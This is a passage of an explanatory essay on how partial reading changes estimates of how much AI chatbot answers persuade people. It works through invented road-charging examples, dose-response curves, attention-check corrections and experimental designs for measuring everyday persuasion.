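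Simply comparing people who read the answer with people who didn't can misstate how much it persuaded them. *Inference of Sample Complier Average Causal Effects in Completely Randomized Experiments* (2023) explains that comparing people by the treatment they actually received generally gives a biased estimate, because the groups are no longer alike. For example, a commuter who dreads a new charge on drivers may read every word, while someone who never drives may close the answer at once, and the two would have rated the policy differently even if neither had read the answer.

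With AI answers, the assumption most likely to fail is that non-readers don't move, because people can take an answer's length alone as a sign that it is right. If the 60% who ignored the answer each moved by 1 point for this reason, they contributed 0.6 of the 4 points, and the effect among readers is 8.5 points instead of 10. A researcher who is unsure whether non-readers moved by 0 or 1 point can report a range of 8.5 to 10. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes more formal methods for setting limits on what the effect could be, instead of giving a single estimate.

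### Counting the readers

Attention checks can overcount or undercount attentive readers, and Nakamura and Imai reanalysed two published experiments to show how much this changes the results. In one, by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, people read an article about a proposed Ku Klux Klan rally that emphasised either free speech or public safety. The public safety version lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points among all 376 people, and by 39.7 points among those who passed all four attention checks. After correcting for mistakes in the checks, Nakamura and Imai estimated the effect among attentive people at 47.9 points, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample was attentive. The sample was small and the margins of error overlap, so the gap between the estimates could be partly due to chance.

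The other experiment, by Guess and colleagues, gave people ten tips for spotting false news and then asked three questions about the tips. On the first attempt, 65.6% of people answered all three correctly, but Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6% had taken in the tips. Dividing the overall effect by the lower figure makes the effect among readers 27% larger than dividing by the higher one. A strict check can therefore exaggerate how persuasive a text is, because it misses some of the people who took it in.

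This correction needs at least three pass-or-fail attention checks. Three checks can produce eight patterns of results. A researcher can use the share of people with each pattern to work out how many people were attentive, and how often attentive and inattentive people pass each check. This works only if attentiveness and characteristics measured beforehand, such as age, fully explain why people who pass one check tend to pass the others.

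Partial reading would probably break that condition. Someone who reads the first third of the road-charging answer could pass two questions about its opening and fail one about its ending. The method also sorts people into two groups, attentive and inattentive, so it can't distinguish someone who read a third from someone who read everything. Nakamura and Imai are working on a version for more detailed measurements, such as eye tracking.

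### Adding up the reading depths

When people read different amounts, the effect on the whole population is a sum:

population effect = sum over all reading depths of (share of people at that depth × effect at that depth)

The shares come from observing how people read, and the effects come from the dose-response curve. That curve is usually unknown, so the table shows results for the invented case under several possible curves.

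| How persuasion depends on reading | Effect on the 20% who read everything | Effect on the 50% who read a third | Effect on the 30% who read nothing | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to depth | 10 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| With the square root of depth | 10 | 5.8 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Only complete reading persuades | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Square root, plus a 1-point length cue for everyone who doesn't finish | 10 | 6.8 | 1 | 5.7 |

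The proportional row treats every part of the answer as equally persuasive. People who read everything contribute 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and people who read a third contribute 0.5 × 3.3, or about 1.7. The square-root row suits an answer whose early arguments are the most persuasive, because it gives people who read a third 0.58 of the full effect. People might need to read the whole answer to be persuaded if its argument makes sense only at the conclusion. The last row assumes that everyone who doesn't finish finds the case somewhat stronger because it is long, including people who only see the answer on their screen.

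All four rows use the same laboratory result and reading behaviour, yet the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. A careful analyst would report the range from 2.0 to 5.7 unless they had a good reason to prefer one curve.

Using the average reading depth (37% here) instead of the sum gives the right answer only in the proportional case. On the square-root curve, a person who reads 37% moves 6.1 points, but the population moves 4.9 on average. The curve is steepest near zero, so people who read nothing lower the average by more than people who read everything raise it.

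Partial reading also complicates the division described earlier. In the proportional case, the effect of assignment is 3.7 points. Dividing this by the 20% who finished gives 18 points, nearly twice the true effect of reading everything, because the 3.7 points include changes among people who read a third. Dividing by the 70% who read anything gives 5.2 points, which is a correct average for those people but wouldn't apply to another group in which more people finished.

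Discounting a laboratory estimate for partial attention can make it less accurate. Suppose an answer's arguments are weak, so it moves people who read all of it by only 2 points, but moves people who stop after the first third, before the flaws become obvious, by 4. If 20% of people read everything, 50% stop after the first third and 30% read nothing, the population effect is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.4 points. This is already higher than the laboratory estimate of 2 points, so a discount would increase the error.

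This calculation works best for a single answer with fixed text. Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that a participant and a chatbot create a conversation together, so random assignment doesn't fix what either of them writes. A skimmer might reply "ok" and get a general restatement, while a careful reader might ask about disabled drivers and get new evidence. Because the two conversations contain different text, reading a third of one isn't equivalent to reading a third of the other.

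### When laboratory participants skim too

The 10 points in the invented case are the effect of reading the whole answer. A real experiment measures the effect on its own participants, who may also skip parts.

Suppose laboratory participants read 80% of the answer on average and moved 10 points. If persuasion is proportional to the share of the answer read, they would have moved 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 points if they had read everything. Applying the everyday reading depths to 12.5 gives 4.6 points, compared with 3.7 before the correction. Ignoring their inattention therefore makes the everyday effect look too small.

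In the proportional case, only the ratio between the two average reading depths matters (37% to 80%, or 46%). An eye tracker that misses a quarter of the words people take in will therefore add little error to the estimate if it misses the same share in both settings. The error would be larger if a researcher measured reading by eye tracking in the laboratory but by scrolling at home.

With a curved response, the estimate depends on how reading varied among participants as well as on the average. The square-root curve gives an everyday effect of 5.5 points if every participant read 80% of the answer, but 6.1 points if 80% of participants read all of it and the rest read none. If a paper reports only the average reading time, we can't tell which case applies.

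### When careful readers and skimmers respond differently

So far, the example has assumed that everyone responds the same way to the same amount of text. Suppose instead that half of the population reads 60% of the answer and would move 4 points if they read it all, perhaps because they already know the subject. The other half reads 10% and would move 16 points. A lab study in which everyone read the whole answer would find an average effect of 10 points. In everyday use, people read 35% of the answer on average. Multiplying the two gives 3.5 points.

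If persuasion is proportional to reading depth, the careful half moves 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points and the other half moves 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 points, so the true average is only 2.0 points. Multiplying the averages gives too high an estimate because the people who are easiest to persuade read the least. This method leaves out the covariance between reading depth and persuadability, which is −1.5 points here.

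If the pattern were reversed, and the people who read 60% would move 16 points while those who read 10% would move 4, the true figure would be 5.0 and multiplying would give too low an estimate. This could happen if people read closely because they are undecided and want help making up their minds.

The experiments on Chinese state news and US cable television mostly suggest that people who avoid a message are easier to persuade, although some of the television evidence is mixed. People who start reading a chatbot's answer and then stop may differ from people who would never have chosen the article or programme, so the same may not be true of them. Research on attentive participants can't settle whether it is. Nakamura and Imai's corrected estimates apply to the people who engaged with a text, and don't show how the others would have responded if they had read it.

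### When a weaker message does better

Differences in reading can change which of two messages persuades more people. Suppose a short answer about road charging moves its readers by 6 points, and 80% of recipients read it in full while the rest ignore it. Its population effect is 4.8 points. The long answer has an effect of 10 points in a laboratory, but it moves the population by 3.7 points in the proportional case.

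This reversal also depends on the curve. With the square-root curve, the long answer moves opinion by 4.9 points, about the same as the short one. Adding the length cue raises the long answer's effect to 5.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the short one. If an answer persuades only people who read all of it, the short answer has more than twice the effect of the long one.

The same reasoning applies to a real comparison in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. If people who abandon either one aren't persuaded at all, the message has a larger average effect when the share of people who complete the conversation is less than about two-thirds (1 ÷ 1.52) of the share who read the message. For example, if 80% of people would read the message,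 about 53% would have to complete the conversation for it to have the same effect. That is a high completion rate to expect for a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, even with paid participants.

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a broader version of this argument. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely that many times as persuasive as an average one. Reading depth varies less than audience size, since nobody can read more than 100% of an answer. But in the invented case, the share who finish differs fourfold between the two answers while the effects differ less than twofold, so the difference in reading still matters more.

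A company or regulator that ranks models by how much they persuade people in laboratory studies could therefore worry about the wrong model. The ranking is most reliable when the models write answers of similar length and layout, because people will probably read similar amounts of each.

### Which inputs are known

Most of the numbers that go into these calculations are uncertain, and they are uncertain to different degrees.

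| Input | Available evidence | How far it can be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when nearly everyone reads | Large randomised experiments with paid participants | Good for the models and issues tested |
| How much paid participants read | Reading times in a few persuasion experiments, and eye tracking in other tasks | Rough |
| Shares of ordinary users at each depth | Chatbot logs, and scrolling on search summaries | Mostly a guess for political answers |
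| Shape of the dose-response curve | Comparisons of shorter and longer messages | It probably flattens, but the exact shape is a guess |
| Effect of length or layout on people who barely read | Older experiments on the number of arguments | The size is a guess, and the direction can vary |
| Whether people who stop early are easier to persuade | Experiments with news articles and television | A guess for chatbots |

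Pooling existing studies won't improve the estimate of the curve much. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies and sorted their messages into three groups: under 200 words, 200 to 500 words, and multi-round dialogues. Those groups are too broad to show whether the second hundred words add as much as the first. The studies also differed in topic and in how they measured persuasion, so any difference between the groups could be due to something other than length.

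Simulations can't replace studies of human readers, because a language model processes all the text it is given. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that longer arguments were generally more persuasive when one AI agent tried to convince another, although very long ones could dilute the effect. This result doesn't show what happens when a person loses interest partway through.

The slope of 0.30 points per claim from the UK experiments doesn't measure how much each extra claim persuades the person reading it either, since it comes from comparing sets of instructions. The median expert whom Chen and colleagues surveyed guessed that an unskippable video advert would keep 14% of its survey effect. That would reduce a 10-point effect to 1.4 points, lower than any row of the table, but the experts were guessing about video adverts rather than AI answers.

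Better data on reading would help but would not be enough, because the estimate also depends on the curve relating persuasion to the share of the answer read. If only 10% of people read everything, 40% read a third and half read nothing, the population effect falls from 3.7 to 2.3 points when persuasion is proportional to the share read, and from 4.9 to 3.3 when it is proportional to the square root of that share. These changes are large, but the choice of curve matters at least as much. Chatbot companies could supply the reading data from their own records, but finding the curve takes experiments.

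### Varying length and order

The most direct way to measure how persuasion depends on the amount read is to vary that amount at random. Hackenburg and colleagues did something close to this in their 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans. In one condition, they limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the human debaters' messages. Its replies averaged 55 words instead of 294, and arrived after about 92 seconds instead of less than one. The models didn't keep to the length they were given, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the average was right.

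The unrestricted AI moved opinion by about 14 points and made 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. The restricted AI's effect was 4.2 points smaller, so it kept roughly 70% of the effect with a fifth of the words per reply and about 12 claims per conversation. Conversations lasted about six and a half turns in both conditions, so the difference doesn't come from people ending the conversation sooner.

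This is the best evidence so far that the curve flattens. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, persuasion also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 went with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. If the first third of the road-charging answer kept 70% of the full effect, the population effect in the invented case would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 points.

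That figure is probably too high, because a short message gets to the point sooner than the opening of a long answer. The experiment also changed both the length and the delay. A 90-second wait might bore people or give them time to think of objections, and either could account for some of the 4.2 points.

A cleaner experiment would keep the delay the same and cut a single text at different points. Some participants would read the first 200 words of the road-charging answer, some the first 400 and some all 600. Others would read a 200-word summary of the whole case, to compare a complete short answer with the start of a long one. A text that breaks off may seem odd, and it hides the full length that a real skimmer would see. Researchers could address both problems by showing the rest of the answer as blurred lines to half of the people who get a shortened text.

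Randomising the order of the arguments would show whether their position matters. Suppose the answer has three equally long parts, one worth 6 points and the others worth 2 points each. In the invented case, 20% of people read everything and 50% read only the first part. The population therefore moves 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 points if the strongest part comes first, but only 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 points if it comes last. An experiment in which everyone reads to the end would not show this difference, because people who read everything move 10 points whatever the order.

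Order can also matter to careful readers, for instance if a weak opening makes them distrust what follows. A good design would therefore test each order on people who have to read everything and on people who can stop early. If order matters more among those who can stop, partial reading is the likely reason. The design suits arguments that stand alone, since one that relies on an earlier definition can't be moved to the top without it.

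A researcher can randomise the length of a single reply partway through a conversation. Fresh and Shin recommend randomising closer to whatever the researcher wants to study, because people who prompt long replies from a chatbot may differ from people who prompt short ones. The result applies only to the point in the conversation where the length was randomised. For example, a long reply may be welcome after a question but tiresome after "ok".

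### Letting people skip

Researchers could give people the same answer but randomly assign some to read it all and others to leave whenever they like, with the same pay and something else to look at. A matching control group would get a neutral text under the same rules. Researchers would measure everyone's opinion afterwards, including people who left after two seconds. If the answer moves opinion by 10 points when people have to read it and 3.7 when they are free to leave, the discount is 63%. This calculation doesn't require assuming how persuasion depends on the amount read.

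This design measures the effect of assignment directly and needs few assumptions beyond random assignment. Its main weakness is that the discount may not hold outside the experiment. People who signed up for a survey may feel they ought to read, even if the instructions say they don't have to, and choosing between an answer and a page of cat pictures isn't much like being interrupted in everyday life, such as by a bus arriving. Researchers would also have to keep the people who skip the answer in the survey, because if they drop out, the remaining sample no longer gives a fair comparison.

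Existing studies already use parts of this design. Hackenburg and colleagues let people leave a conversation after two turns without losing their fee, though few did. The Washington Post's trial of AI search answers let readers ignore the AI text while the newspaper recorded their clicks and time on the page. A persuasion experiment would have to add a later survey of readers in both groups.

### Asking later, without warning

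People read more slowly when they expect questions. To avoid this, researchers could place the AI answer inside an ordinary-looking task, such as planning a trip into the city, then ask about road charging several days later in a seemingly unrelated survey. Participants could agree in advance to a series of surveys without knowing which parts belong together, and the researchers would explain everything at the end.

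Hiding an experiment's purpose has two opposing effects on persuasion. Participants who don't expect a test will probably read less, which should reduce the effect of strong arguments. They will also be less wary, which should make them easier to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that people were harder to persuade when a card told them beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them. An unannounced experiment measures the combined effect but can't separate the two.

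Opinions also drift back during the delay. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. This follow-up wasn't in the original plan, so participants probably didn't expect it. Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 3.7 points in the invented case faded by the same proportion, about half a point would remain. A study would need a very large sample to detect that, so a gap of a few days is more practical than one of several months.

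Participants in the follow-up did not expect a later survey, but they had still rated the issue just before and after a paid conversation. A fully unannounced experiment would drop those ratings or hide them among questions on many other subjects. It would also need more care over consent than a standard survey. The anger over the Reddit experiment came largely from people who had never agreed to take part.

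### Encouraging some people to read

Researchers can also give everyone the same answer, let them stop reading whenever they like, and randomly encourage half to finish. They might offer a small bonus for answering a question about the last paragraph, or tell them the answer takes under three minutes to read. Comparing the opinions of the two halves shows the effect of the extra reading, without comparing people who chose to read with people who chose not to.

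In the invented case, suppose encouragement leads 30% of people to read the whole answer instead of stopping after a third. If persuasion is proportional to depth, the encouraged group's average opinion will be 2.0 points higher than the other group's. Dividing that difference by 30% gives 6.7 points, which is the effect of the last two-thirds of the answer on the people who read further because of the encouragement. The same calculation gives 4.2 points for the square-root curve and 10 points if only complete reading persuades. Researchers can therefore use this design to tell the curves apart, at least for those people.

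The encouragement experiment needs large samples, because dividing by 30% multiplies the statistical error by more than three. With 5,000 people in each group and ratings that have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 2.6 points, too wide to reliably distinguish an effect of 6.7 points from one of 4.2. If the encouragement changed the reading of only 5% of people, the margin would be about 16 points and the experiment would be nearly useless.

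The encouragement must also affect opinion only through reading. A bonus for a correct answer might make people think harder about the text, and a note that calls the answer "worth reading" might make its argument seem more credible. A neutral reminder is safer but probably weaker. The encouragement must not make anyone read less, either. Fresh and Shin warn that attempts to make people engage with a conversation may draw some in and put others off. If that happens, the division no longer gives a clear average.

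Combining these designs is harder than running them separately. Crossing two lengths, two argument orders, and encouragement or none creates a factorial experiment with eight groups. If everyone read what they were given, a researcher could estimate every effect at once. But Blackwell and Pashley (2024), in *Bounds on causal effects in $2^K$ factorial experiments with non-compliance*, point out that when people don't comply with each part of their assignment, researchers can't estimate the average effects without strong assumptions. For example, a reminder might get someone to finish a short answer but make them give up sooner on a long one. Blackwell and Pashley show how to calculate limits on the effects under milder assumptions when the outcome has a fixed minimum and maximum, as a rating from 0 to 100 does.
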